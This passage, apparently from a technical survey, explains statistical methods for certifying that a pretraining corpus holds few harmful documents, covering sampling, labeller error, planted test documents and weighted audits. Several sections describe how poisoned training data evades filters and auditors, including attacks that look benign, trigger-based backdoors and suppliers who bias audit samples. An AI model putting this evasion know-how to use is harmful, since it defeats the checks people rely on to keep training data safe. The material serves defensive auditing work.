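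Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove every training step at this scale. In their system, the holder commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the holder proves how well the model predicts it. The operations they measured took 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion parameters. That is practical, but the proof doesn't tie the model to the committed corpus, since a model trained on other documents could get the same score. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, also avoid proving every step, but they tie the model to an authorised dataset using signed metadata and commitments to the model's parameters.

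An auditor can also rerun part of the training. In *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the holder of the training run seals a record of every step and saves the model at intervals. A random value drawn later selects some steps, and the auditor reruns them from the nearest saved copy. On models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the reruns reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly. However, the auditor has to see the data and the model, and the prototype does not yet check that the training text comes from a committed dataset.

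Replay can also miss rare events. If one step in 200 is false, rerunning ten random steps has only a 5% chance of including it. A large pretraining run has many more steps than that, and 250 short poisoned documents could fit into one of them.

A model temporarily fits its recent training text unusually well, and *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses this to help a verifier detect whether a particular document was in the training data. An auditor worried about omissions needs evidence that the developers used no other data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) partly addresses this with a method for showing that a given piece of data was not used, but the auditor still has to know which data to check.

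These methods all check whether the training followed the record. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list data poisoning as a limitation of ZKAudit, because a valid proof can tie a model to a corpus full of poisoned documents. The random audit is still needed to find out what the corpus contains.

### A corpus that grows during the audit

Crawlers keep adding pages to some corpora. The cleanest solution is to commit to the current list and treat each later batch as a separate corpus with its own commitment and draw. NoCherry's sequence numbers suit this. If a single certificate requires every batch to pass, the auditor can test each one at the full 5% error level. But for a limit of 0.1%, each large batch needs its own sample of 2,995 documents, all clean, so weekly batches would require reading about 156,000 documents a year.

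The auditor could instead sample documents as they arrive. In Bernoulli sampling, the auditor keeps each new document with a fixed probability s. In reservoir sampling, the auditor keeps a sample of constant size k, and the document in position i enters with probability k/i, replacing a random member. Both methods give a fair sample if the supplier chose all the documents beforehand, but may not if the supplier can see the sample and use it to decide what to send next.

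*The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) shows how a supplier who sees which documents the auditor keeps can make the sample unrepresentative. Suppose each document contains a number between 0 and 1, and the supplier starts with 0.5. If the auditor keeps the document, the supplier narrows the range to its upper half, and otherwise to its lower half. The supplier then sends the midpoint of the new range and repeats the process. Every document the auditor keeps has a lower number than every document the auditor rejects, so a Bernoulli sample contains exactly the documents with the smallest numbers. An auditor who later uses the sample to estimate the share of documents with numbers above some value can get an estimate of zero, even if nearly all the documents are above it.

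For a million documents, the attack would need numbers about a million binary digits long, so Ben-Eliezer and Yogev call it "theoretical only". It works because the category, "numbers above this value", depends on which numbers were sampled. The supplier loses this advantage if the auditor writes down the definition of a harmful document before the first document arrives.

A simple score shows why. When a harmful document arrives, add 1 − s to the score if the auditor keeps it and subtract s if not. The expected change is

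s × (1 − s) − (1 − s) × s = 0

A clean document leaves the score unchanged. The supplier decides when to send a harmful document but cannot influence whether the auditor keeps it, so the score is a martingale whatever the supplier's strategy. The final score equals the number of hits minus s × K. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev use a scaled version of this score, and a similar one for reservoir sampling, to prove that the sample's harmful fraction stays close to the true one.

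For one category defined in advance, a reservoir of 2 × ln(2/δ)/ε² documents keeps the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Keeping the error below one percentage point with at least 95% probability takes about 74,000 documents. To cover a family of categories at once, including any picked from it afterwards, the auditor adds the natural logarithm of the number of categories to ln(2/δ). For a million categories, the same guarantee would take about 350,000 documents. A somewhat larger reservoir is representative at every point during sampling, which Bernoulli sampling can't guarantee because its sample is too small at the start.

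These sample sizes are impractical for rare harmful documents, since an error of 0.1 percentage points would take a sample of 7.4 million. An auditor who uses Bernoulli sampling, which keeps each document independently with probability s, needs a far smaller sample if it contains no harmful documents. Each harmful document is left out with probability 1 − s, whatever the supplier has seen, so the chance that the first K0 harmful documents are all left out is (1 − s)^K0. If the final corpus will hold 3.87 billion documents and the limit is 0.1%, K0 is the number of harmful documents at that limit, about 3.87 million. Keeping one document in 1.29 million is then enough to bring this chance down to 5%, and the auditor reads only about 3,000 documents. The same argument fails for reservoir sampling, because later documents can replace a harmful one already in the sample.

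Woodruff and Zhou (2026) warn in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* that, even without malice, ordinary interaction with a system can make its inputs depend on earlier samples. A developer might find harmful pages in an audit sample, tune a filter until it removes them, and then report that the filtered sample is clean. But the filter may recognise only those pages. The developer should commit to the filtered corpus and then draw a new sample from it.

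## When the reader mislabels documents

Even with a fair draw, the reader can mislabel documents. The bounds so far apply to the hit rate, r, which is the fraction of the corpus that the reader would label harmful. The fraction that is actually harmful, p, can be higher or lower.

### Misses and false alarms

Sensitivity, s, is the probability that the reader labels a truly harmful document harmful. Specificity is the probability that the reader labels a harmless document harmless, and one minus the specificity is the false-alarm rate, f. Hits come from both kinds of document:

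r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose 0.1% of the documents in a corpus are harmful, and the reader catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The reader then flags about 0.18% of all documents, and more than half of those flags are false alarms.

Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. Correcting for a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9% lowers the estimate to 2.4%. But the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The standard error of the corrected estimate is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself.

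The formula fails when s equals f, because a reader who flags harmful and harmless documents equally often provides no information about p. If the hit rate is below f, the formula gives a negative p, which means either the assumed error rates don't fit the population or the sample had unusually few flagged documents by chance.

When harm is common, missed detections and false alarms can nearly cancel out in the estimated rate. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a security survey of add-on packages for AI agents, corrected a 26.1% rate of vulnerable packages to 26.5%, using a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. A reader with the same error rates would flag about 5.9% of a corpus in which 0.1% of documents are harmful, and almost 99% of the flagged documents would be harmless.

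Mislabelling affects Pinterest's daily estimates of how many views go to content that breaks its rules. A language model does the labelling, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They calculate that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all hits false, while misses affect the estimate much less. They therefore tune the model's prompt mainly to avoid false alarms, but an auditor who wants an upper limit on p should worry more about misses.

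### Dividing by the sensitivity

False alarms can only add to the hit rate, so r is at least s × p, and

p ≤ r / s

False alarms make the upper bound on the harmful fraction higher than necessary but can't make it false. Misses can make it false if the auditor ignores them. Suppose the reader catches half of the harmful documents and raises no false alarms. A corpus with p = 0.15% then has a hit rate of 0.075%. An audit with a threshold of 0.1% would probably pass this corpus if it ran long enough. The certificate would be correct that the hit rate is below 0.1%, but the harmful fraction would be above it.

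The auditor knows neither r nor s, but can calculate an upper limit U on r and a lower limit L on s. If each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, both are right with probability at least 95%, in which case p is at most U/L. This holds even if the two errors are related. U can come from a confidence sequence, so the auditor can still stop as soon as U/L is low enough.

This conversion gives up some precision by treating every hit as if it might be real. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, also allow for false alarms. They want to certify that a language model's failure rate is below a limit, using another model as the judge. They convert the limit on the true rate into a limit on the judge's rate,

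f + (s − f) × limit

and then lower it to allow for errors in estimating s and f from a small set with human labels. If the judge is good enough, this test passes safe models more often than one that uses the human labels alone.

Their main illustration uses a limit of 25%. For a limit of 0.1%, the auditor would need a very precise estimate of f. If f is 1% and the auditor estimates it from 1,000 harmless documents, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, three times the limit. Reducing it to 0.03 points would take about 110,000 documents that someone has confirmed to be harmless.

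It takes much less work for a careful person to reread the hits. In an audit of 4,000 documents, a reader with a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 40 false hits, which a person can check in a few hours. The auditor then counts only the hits that the person confirms. s must then be the sensitivity of the model and the person together, because the person may clear a document that the model rightly flagged.

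Rereading also removes the safety margin that false alarms can provide. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw hit rate overstates p when p is below f/(f + 1 − s) and understates it when p is above. Without false alarms, that threshold is zero, so the hit rate understates p whenever the reader misses anything.

### Planted test documents

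To measure sensitivity, the auditor needs documents known to be harmful. If one document in 1,000 is harmful, an expert would have to read about 100,000 to find 100 of them. It is easier to collect harmful documents elsewhere and mix them in with the sampled ones. These planted documents are not part of the corpus, so the auditor leaves them out when calculating U.

The lower limit L is calculated exactly, like the upper limit on hits. If the reader flags all m plants, L is alpha^(1/m), where alpha is the error level for this part of the audit. The table uses 100 plants and splits the 5% error level evenly between the two limits. If the auditor already knew that the reader was perfect, the full 5% could go to the limit on hits, and the audit would need 2,995 clean documents.

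| Plants flagged out of 100 | Lower limit on s | Documents needed to certify 0.1%, if none is a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.4% | 3,830 |
| 90 | 82.4% | 4,480 |
| 80 | 70.8% | 5,210 |
| 50 | 39.8% | 9,260 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 75,300 |

A moderately unreliable reader therefore adds some reading to the audit, while a very poor one makes the audit impractical. If the reader flags none of the plants, L is zero and no amount of reading supports a certificate.

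The auditor has to fix the number of plants in advance. If the audit of the real documents ends early, the reader should read the remaining plants before the auditor calculates L, since stopping after a lucky run of catches would make L too high.

Approximate formulas can be badly wrong when there are few plants. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen's confidence interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Feng and colleagues' threshold also relies on one, and it allows for no error in s if the judge catches every harmful example in the human-labelled set. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this problem with a Bayesian calculation that doesn't treat an estimated sensitivity of 100% as known. The exact limit also avoids it, since L is only 83% when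 the reader catches 20 plants out of 20.

Plants can be much more common in the reading pile than harmful documents are in the corpus. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays unbiased in that case, provided the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate in both sets. Three other methods they examined, including the popular prediction-powered inference, became biased in their simulations. An auditor who divides by L needs only the sensitivity to be the same in both sets.

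Human readers may miss harmful documents because people tend to miss things that are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that miss rates in visual search can rise from 10% to 30–40% when targets become rare. People see the targets about as well as before but want more evidence before saying that one is present. Trained radiologists and airport screeners make the same mistake, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

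Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments with road hazards, faces and blood cells in which the effect appeared only when participants learned after each answer whether it was right. All of this research used images, so it may not carry over to reading. Still, it takes little effort to scatter the plants thinly, keep their positions secret and withhold the results until the end. A model that labels each document in a separate call cannot detect how rare the hits are. If the auditor hides 40 plants among about 4,040 sampled documents and the reader catches them all, L is 91%, which is just enough to certify a bound of 0.1% if none of the sampled documents is a hit.

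The planted documents should go through every step of the audit, including the one that records the final label. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 defects in them. The model that scored the conversations had flagged many of the problems, and in a set of 220 it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But the pass-or-fail check never used the model's scores or notes, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. With no hits and no false alarms, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives p = 0 for any sensitivity above zero, so it can't reveal such a fault, whereas a few planted bad conversations would have.

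The main weakness of plants is that L applies only to the kind of harm they represent. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) reports that a GPT-4o prompt for finding harmful web pages had a sensitivity of 87% for sexual content but only 57% for ideological harm, such as health disinformation. An auditor whose plants are mostly pornography would get an L that is too high for a corpus whose harmful pages are mostly disinformation.

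The auditor can test each type of harm separately and use the smallest of the lower limits on sensitivity, without dividing the 2.5% among the types. The overall sensitivity is an average over the types, so it is at least as high as the sensitivity for the hardest type. The smallest limit can therefore exceed the overall sensitivity only if the limit for the hardest type exceeds that type's true sensitivity. The chance of that is at most 2.5%. This reasoning doesn't cover types of harm that the auditor hasn't thought to plant.

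### What published harm rates measure

Mendu and colleagues labelled 3 million web pages with their prompt, a million each from Common Crawl and two filtered corpora derived from it, C4 and FineWeb. They call a page toxic if it promotes harm, and topical if it only discusses a harmful subject, as a news report or a guide to suicide prevention might. They labelled 4.1% of Common Crawl pages toxic, 2.1% of C4 pages and 3.9% of FineWeb pages. Another 3.4% of Common Crawl pages, 6.8% of C4 pages and 10.6% of FineWeb pages were topical. Counting these as harmful too would give much higher rates, and FineWeb's would be the highest.

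With a million pages sampled per corpus, the sampling error is at most about 0.04 percentage points. The reader's errors matter far more. On 491 pages labelled by two experts, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it labelled toxic were toxic. With the same prompt, Gemini 2 Flash found 55% of the toxic pages, Gemma 2 27B found 23%, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. The published rates are therefore the share of pages that GPT-4o labels toxic with this one prompt.

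These test results can't be used directly to correct the rates. The experts assigned 167 toxic labels. If each belongs to a different page, the prompt wrongly flagged about 6% of the other pages in the test. But it flagged only 4.1% of Common Crawl in total, so the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a harmful fraction of about −3%. The harmless test pages were probably unusually difficult, because the researchers had drawn most of their candidates from about 50,000 pages, out of a million, that a broader prompt had already flagged.

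This selection also makes the 79% sensitivity less certain, because few pages that the broader prompt missed could have entered the test. Mendu and colleagues checked that prompt beforehand on about 200 pages found through search engines, and it caught everything it should have. Those pages have the same limitation as plants, because they cover only the harms that someone thought to search for.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used the SafeLM classifier to label documents from the Dolma 3 mix, the data used to train Olmo 3. SafeLM is a small model that scores each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and the paper counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. After removing duplicates within each file, it found that 4.7% of documents were harmful by this measure and 1.0% scored 5.

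They then had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore some of the flagged documents. Of 975 that the classifier had scored 5 (severe), Claude rated 2.7% as severe and 61% as benign. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, chemical safety sheets and source code. Of the documents that the classifier had scored 3, Claude gave 85% a lower score, below the threshold for harm. The researchers accepted many false alarms because they used the scores mainly to choose which documents would get a short moral reflection, and a false alarm there only adds a reflection to a harmless document.

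The low confirmation rate doesn't prove that the corpus contains little harm. Minder and colleagues point out that they rescored only documents with scores of 3 or more, so they never measured how many harmful documents the classifier had missed. The flagged documents that Claude considered severe make up roughly 0.04% of the corpus. If one in 1,000 of the unflagged documents were also severe, they would add 0.095%, more than twice as much. Claude's error rates in this task are also unknown, so "confirmed" here means only that a second model agreed.

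The rates of 4.1%, 3.9% and 4.7% measure different things, so they don't show that these corpora are about equally harmful. The first two are the shares of pages that GPT-4o, given a prompt, classified as promoting harm. The third is the share of documents that a small classifier scored above a severity threshold, and that classifier is usually wrong about its most severe category. The Dolma 3 mix also contains code and scientific papers.

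Comparisons within Mendu and colleagues' study are safer because the same reader labeled all three corpora, but they are still imperfect. About half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl are sexual, the type the prompt finds most reliably, so the prompt may miss a larger share of the toxic pages in the other two corpora.

### Filtering and auditing with the same classifier

Developers often use a classifier to remove harmful documents before training. An auditor who uses the same classifier at the same threshold will find nothing, because the filter has already removed every document the classifier would flag. Minder and colleagues trained one comparison model so that it did not learn from documents that SafeLM had scored 3 or more. An audit with SafeLM at that threshold would find no harmful documents in the model's effective training data, however many SafeLM had missed.

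Suppose a corpus of 10 million documents contains 100,000 harmful ones. A classifier with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate removes 80,000 harmful documents and 99,000 harmless ones. About 9.8 million documents remain, of which 20,000, or 0.2%, are harmful. An auditor then runs the same classifier on 3,700 random documents from the remaining corpus. It gets no hits because it has already removed every document it flags, so U is 0.1%. Using planted harmful documents, the auditor finds that the classifier's sensitivity is at least 75% and certifies that at most 0.13% of the documents are harmful. This certificate is false, and repeating the audit would give the same false result. Reading more documents would only lower the certified limit further below the true fraction.

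The plants correctly measured the classifier's sensitivity on the original corpus, but its sensitivity on the filtered corpus is zero. The auditor should therefore run the plants through the developer's filter first and test the reader only on those that survive. Here about 20 of every 100 plants would survive, the classifier would flag none of them, and L would be zero. With a different reader, the surviving plants would measure that reader's sensitivity on the filtered corpus, but the auditor would need to start with about 500 plants for 100 to survive.

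A reader that differs from the filter can still miss the same documents. Mendu and colleagues trained a smaller model, HarmFormer, on labels from their GPT-4o prompt. HarmFormer finds 81% of the pages that the prompt labels toxic, but this figure measures agreement with the prompt. If a developer filters a corpus with the prompt, the harmful pages that remain are those the prompt missed, and HarmFormer learned to imitate those errors. Its sensitivity on that corpus could be far below 81%.

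### Poison that looks ordinary

An attacker can try to lower the reader's sensitivity by writing poisoned documents that look harmless. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack on datasets used for fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. The poisoned data made models favourable towards a chosen person, country or religion. The attack worked on several families of models and survived all 11 data-level defences tested, although some weakened it.

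Four of the filters flagged between 0.1% and 5.8% of poisoned examples, even though two of them were set up with detailed knowledge of the attack. On clean data, two of the filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8%. Sensitivity was therefore no better than the false-alarm rate, and the Rogan-Gladen formula fails in that case. The safe conversion fails too. If s and f are both 5%, the hit rate is 5% whatever the corpus contains, so r/s gives a limit of 100%.

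When Draganov and colleagues tried two of the filters on a conventional attack, in which an odd trigger word appears in the text, both caught every poisoned example. An auditor who planted 100 documents of that kind would have calculated an L of 96%, but that figure would not have applied to the new attack.

Even the 5.8% is not a safe value for s, because an attacker who knows which reader the auditor uses can keep rewriting the poison until the reader passes it. Against such an attacker, the auditor can't claim any sensitivity above zero, so U/L has no finite value. A certificate can cover only the kinds of poison that the auditor has tested.

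The poisoned examples looked benign to Draganov and colleagues, but the researchers did not formally test whether people would notice anything. They fine-tuned on at most tens of thousands of examples, most often with every example poisoned, so their experiments don't show that the attack would work if poisoned examples were a small fraction of a pretraining corpus. In their tests, the attack's strength depended on the poisoned share of the data.

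Individual documents may also contain nothing for a reader to find. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that models can pick up traits from data that never mentions those traits, even after rigorous filtering. If the documents are individually harmless and the effect comes from training on many of them together, none meets a written definition of a harmful document. K is then zero, and a certificate to that effect is correct even though training on the corpus changes how the model behaves.

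The auditor could instead count documents that an attacker planted, but then the label depends on where a document came from, which the text may not reveal. Draganov and colleagues recommend checking the origin of data, looking for patterns across the whole dataset and testing the trained model. In their tests, asking the model direct questions exposed the simple version of the attack every time, but it also made a clean model look suspicious about 30% of the time. The questions worked much less well when the behaviour appeared only in response to a trigger.

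## Using a cheap classifier to decide what to read

A careful reader is slow, but a small classifier can score every document in a corpus. Although the scores are too unreliable to use as labels, they can help choose which documents to read, and the reader then decides which are hits. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume here that the reader makes no mistakes. The corrections for misses and false alarms work as before.

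An auditor can use the scores to split the corpus into strata, such as flagged and unflagged documents, and sample each separately. The auditor can also draw suspicious documents more often than others, or treat each score as a prediction of the label and use the sample only to estimate how wrong the predictions are.

Suppose a corpus has 500 million documents and the classifier flags 25 million (5%) of them. The auditor wants to certify that at most 0.1% of the documents in the corpus are harmful. Suppose also that 100,000 documents (0.02%) are harmful and the classifier flags 90,000 of them, but the auditor knows neither number. The harmful share is then 0.36% among flagged documents and about 0.002% among the rest.

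### Drawing suspicious documents more often

If the auditor draws flagged documents more often, the plain hit rate will be too high, because the sample contains more suspicious documents than the corpus does. Weighting each hit corrects this. Let q_i be the probability of drawing document i, and let x_i be 1 if the document is harmful and 0 if not. The auditor records

Z = w_i × x_i, where w_i = 1/(N × q_i)

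This is the inverse-probability weight. A document drawn at ten times the uniform rate counts for a tenth. To get the expected value of Z, we multiply each possible value by its probability and add:

Σ q_i × x_i / (N × q_i) = Σ x_i / N = p

The q_i cancel, so Z averages p whatever the classifier's quality, as long as every harmful document has some chance of being drawn.

The betting audit now multiplies wealth by 1 − lambda × (Z − p0), where p0 is the limit. The corpus is so large that the value subtracted from Z stays close to p0 throughout the audit. Let W be the largest weight of any document. If the auditor drew that document and it were harmful, the multiplier would be 1 − lambda × (W − p0), and wealth would become negative if lambda were above 1/(W − p0). The auditor sets lambda before the draw, so a single document with a huge weight limits every bet, even if it is never drawn. A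 clean document can then multiply wealth by at most W/(W − p0), and reaching a wealth of 20 takes about 3W/p0 clean documents. At a limit of 0.1%, that is the usual 3,000 documents if all weights are 1, but 3 million if the largest weight is 1,000.

The auditor therefore needs a cap on the weights, and can easily get one by drawing about half the sample uniformly. Before each draw, the auditor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the auditor draws uniformly from the whole corpus; otherwise, the auditor uses the scores to guide the draw. Every document then has a probability of at least 1/(2N) of being chosen on each draw, so no weight exceeds 2. Hait (2026) warns in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* that a sampling plan that minimises variance can still widen a sequential bound if it is "too spiky", because the bound also depends on the largest weight.

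If tails means drawing a random flagged document in the example, flagged documents make up 52.5% of the draws and have a weight of 0.095, while the others have a weight of 2. The variance of Z falls from 0.0002 to 0.000057, so estimating p to the same precision takes less than a third as many reads.

The certificate, though, now takes 5,990 clean documents instead of 2,995. At the true rates, the best constant bet needs about 8,300 reads on average, compared with 6,300 for uniform draws. Reading more flagged documents helps an estimate because most harmful documents are flagged, but to issue a certificate the auditor has to rule out harmful documents among the unflagged ones, which are now read half as often.

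### Subtracting the prediction

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. For a corpus, the estimate of p is

average prediction over all documents − average of (prediction − label) over the documents read

The second term, called the rectifier, corrects the classifier's bias. If the classifier has scored every document, the first term has no sampling error, so the margin of error depends on the variance of the prediction errors instead of the variance of the labels. Suppose 30% of documents are harmful and the classifier is right about 95% of all documents. The variance is 0.21 for the labels and at most 0.05 for the errors, so the auditor needs to read only about a quarter as many documents.

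The method does much worse in the example with rare harm. If the auditor predicts 1 for every flagged document and 0 for the rest, nearly 5% of all predictions are false alarms. The errors have a variance of 0.047, compared with 0.0002 for the labels, and the interval is about 15 times as wide as it would be without the classifier. It is better to predict the true rates, 0.36% for a flagged document and 0.002% for an unflagged one. But this reduces the variance by only 0.3% compared with using no classifier, because 99.64% of flagged documents are clean and they get the same prediction as the harmful ones.

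The paper's main intervals rely on a normal approximation, which fails when few hits are expected. The paper also gives non-asymptotic intervals, and an auditor could instead use the corrected values in a betting audit.

### From misstated money to harmful text

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, put weights, predictions and betting together for company accounts. A company reports N transactions, and an auditor can check any of them at some expense. Let π(i) be transaction i's share of the total reported value and f(i) the fraction of its value that is misstated. The auditor wants to know the misstated share of all the money,

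m = Σ π(i) × f(i)

A risk-limiting financial audit produces an interval for m that is no wider than a chosen width and contains the true value with at least a chosen probability.

The same formula can measure harmful text. Let π(i) be document i's share of the corpus's tokens, and f(i) the fraction of its tokens that are harmful. If the auditor judges only whole documents, f(i) is 0 or 1. Then m is the fraction of the corpus's tokens that are harmful, so a book counts for more than a one-line maths question.

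To test a value of m, the auditor does the following for each draw:

1. Choose a probability q_t(i) for every unread document, using only the scores and earlier results.
2. Calculate the price, which is m minus the harmful text found so far: μ_t = m − Σ π(j) × f(j), summed over the documents already read.
3. Choose the bet lambda_t, small enough that wealth cannot become negative.
4. Draw a document i, read it, and record Z_t = f(i) × π(i) / q_t(i).
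5. Multiply wealth by 1 − lambda_t × (Z_t − μ_t).

The expected value of Z_t is the harmful share still unread. If m is the true value, that share equals μ_t, so the bet is fair for every choice of probabilities. With equal π(i) and uniform draws, the process reduces to the unweighted betting process.

Shekhar and colleagues recommend drawing transactions in proportion to their value when no good predictions are available. For every unread item, π(i)/q_t(i) then equals the unread share of the total value. This share is never above 1, so the ratio needs no separate cap. For a corpus, if 2,995 documents drawn in proportion to length are all clean, an auditor can certify that at most 0.1% of the text is harmful.

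Hendriks describes a simple way to make such draws in accounting, which is to lay the book values end to end and pick a random point on the line. A corpus auditor would pick a random token and read the document that contains it, picking again if that document has already been drawn. *K2-V2* has two sets of 2 billion words each, one of short maths questions and one of old books, and they would get about the same number of draws.

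Documents drawn this way are longer than average. If the lengths of the web documents in *K2-V2* follow a log-normal distribution, the drawn documents average about 1,480 words, 2.7 times as many as with uniform draws. An auditor who defines harm passage by passage can avoid the extra reading by looking only at the passage around the chosen token.

Drawing documents in proportion to π(i) × f(i) would be ideal, because every Z_t would then equal the unread harmful share, with no variance. But the auditor would already have to know f(i) for every unread document. Shekhar and colleagues therefore replace f(i) with a score S(i) when S(i) is known to be within, say, 10% of f(i). A corpus auditor can't guarantee that accuracy. A harmful document with a score near zero would have a very large weight, and one with a score of exactly zero would never be drawn.

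When the accuracy of the scores is unknown, they keep the draws proportional to value and add a correction to Z_t:

beta_t × (S(i) − average score expected under q_t)

The correction averages zero whatever the scores are, so it can't bias the audit. The method estimates the correction's weight, beta_t, from the documents already read and lowers it towards zero if the scores turn out to be useless.

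The simulations used accounts in which large transactions were on average 10 to 1,000 times the size of small ones, and aimed for an interval five percentage points wide at a 5% error level. Drawing transactions in proportion to their value required far fewer checks than drawing them uniformly. With uniform draws, the auditor had to check every transaction unless they also used the fact that unread transactions can't be less than 0% or more than 100% misstated. Using scores within 10% of the truth to choose the draws reduced the number of checks further. The correction term helped a lot when scores and misstatements were closely related, but little otherwise.

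A test with house sales from King County, Washington, gave the same ranking. The prices were real, but the researchers generated the misstatements and used scores that correlated with them at 0.71 and 0.82. The correction term helped more at 0.82. These experiments show that the method works, but they give little indication of the savings for a corpus. They used only a few hundred transactions, some of which accounted for a large share of the money, so each check could remove a lot of uncertainty, whereas no single document could do so in a corpus of 500 million.

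### Audits that learn where to look

Two methods from late 2026 update their predictions during the audit and use them to choose what a person should check next. Both give every item a minimum probability of being chosen, which keeps the weights bounded.

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called ATLAS to check 33,403 labelled wildlife records from Kenya, where landowners can earn money for biodiversity and a wrong species label can change the payment. Experts could verify only some of the records. ATLAS groups records by label and camera station, and a Bayesian model predicts how experts would correct each group. ATLAS makes some draws in proportion to group size and the rest in proportion to the number of unread records times the predicted standard deviation, which favours large, uncertain groups. After each check, it adds the weighted prediction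 error to its current estimate and bets on the result.

The goal was to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence. The table gives the median number of checks over 100 runs for the Kenyan records, two sets of labelled images and one set of labelled text. No run went beyond 5,000 checks.

| Method | Kenya | CIFAR-10N | ReImageNet | CleanCoNLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
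| ATLAS, adaptive draws | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |
| ATLAS, uniform draws | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| Financial audit, draws by score | over 5,000 | over 5,000 | 1,671 | 1,575 |
| Financial audit, uniform draws with correction | 2,016 | 2,404 | 2,631 | 233 |
| Prior-posterior ratio | 4,021 | 4,035 | 2,216 | 435 |

The last row is the method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which uses no predictions. On the Kenyan records, ATLAS with uniform draws needs 80% fewer checks than this method. Choosing the records adaptively saves another 26%, and on the other datasets it saves between 4% and 19%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the predictions and the betting rather than from deciding what to read. The financial audit has the lowest median on CleanCoNLL, but a quarter of its runs failed to reach the target within 5,000 checks. Its draws by score did worst on three of the four datasets,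 perhaps because some wrong labels had low scores and therefore large weights.

The guarantee for ATLAS holds for any finite set of records and at every stopping time, even if the predictions are poor. Lin and colleagues tried a purely Bayesian version without this guarantee, which needed a median of only 250 checks to estimate a measure of biodiversity to within 5%. Its interval contained the true value when the audit stopped in 96 of 100 runs, but contained it throughout the audit in only 71, so an auditor who stops for a reason other than reaching the target precision can't rely on it.

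*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for texts that several language models have already judged. For each text, the method calculates a probability of asking a person for a label, decides at random with that probability whether to ask, and weights any label it gets by one over that probability. It also uses earlier human labels to learn how best to combine the models' judgements.

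| Task | Width of interval | Human labels needed | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a language model agrees with human preferences (Chatbot Arena) | 0.10 | 870 | 1,100 |
| Average political leaning of news articles (AllSides) | 0.10 | 483 | 566 |
| Share of headlines that are misinformation (Misinfo) | 0.10 | 616 | 742 |

The savings are between 15% and 21%. On AllSides, they grew as the interval narrowed, reaching 23% at a width of 0.06. Gao and colleagues also simulated simpler rules for choosing which texts people label. Choosing the texts on which the models disagreed most was markedly worse than choosing at random, and choosing texts on which the models were undecided was about as good as random. The best rule checks more of the texts whose human label is hard to predict from everything the models provide. The auditor has to use the labels to learn which texts these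 are.

Their confidence sequence is exact at every sample size, without any assumption about the models' accuracy, but they claim the smallest possible variance only asymptotically. The proof also requires independent draws, and in the experiments with real texts they drew the texts with replacement. An auditor could do the same, or draw without replacement and accept the slightly higher error level calculated earlier for a large corpus.

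In the Misinfo data, 55% of headlines are misinformation, and an interval 0.10 wide is a hundred times the 0.1% limit in the corpus example. These results are good evidence that common things take less work to measure with predictions, but they don't show that the same is true of certifying that something is nearly absent.

### Why the unflagged documents still need thousands of reads

Suppose the auditor could read all 25 million flagged documents and found every one clean. The corpus could still be over the limit if slightly more than 500,000 of the 475 million unflagged documents (0.105%) were harmful. The probability of finding none of them in n unflagged reads is (1 − 0.00105)^n, which falls to 5% at n = 2,845. The classifier therefore reduces the original 2,995 reads by at most 150.

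No weighting or prediction can overcome this, because the classifier passed all of those 500,000 documents and its scores look the same as they would for a clean corpus. The auditor can distinguish the two cases only by reading unflagged documents. Trusting the scores would mean assuming that the classifier misses little, which is what the auditor is trying to establish.

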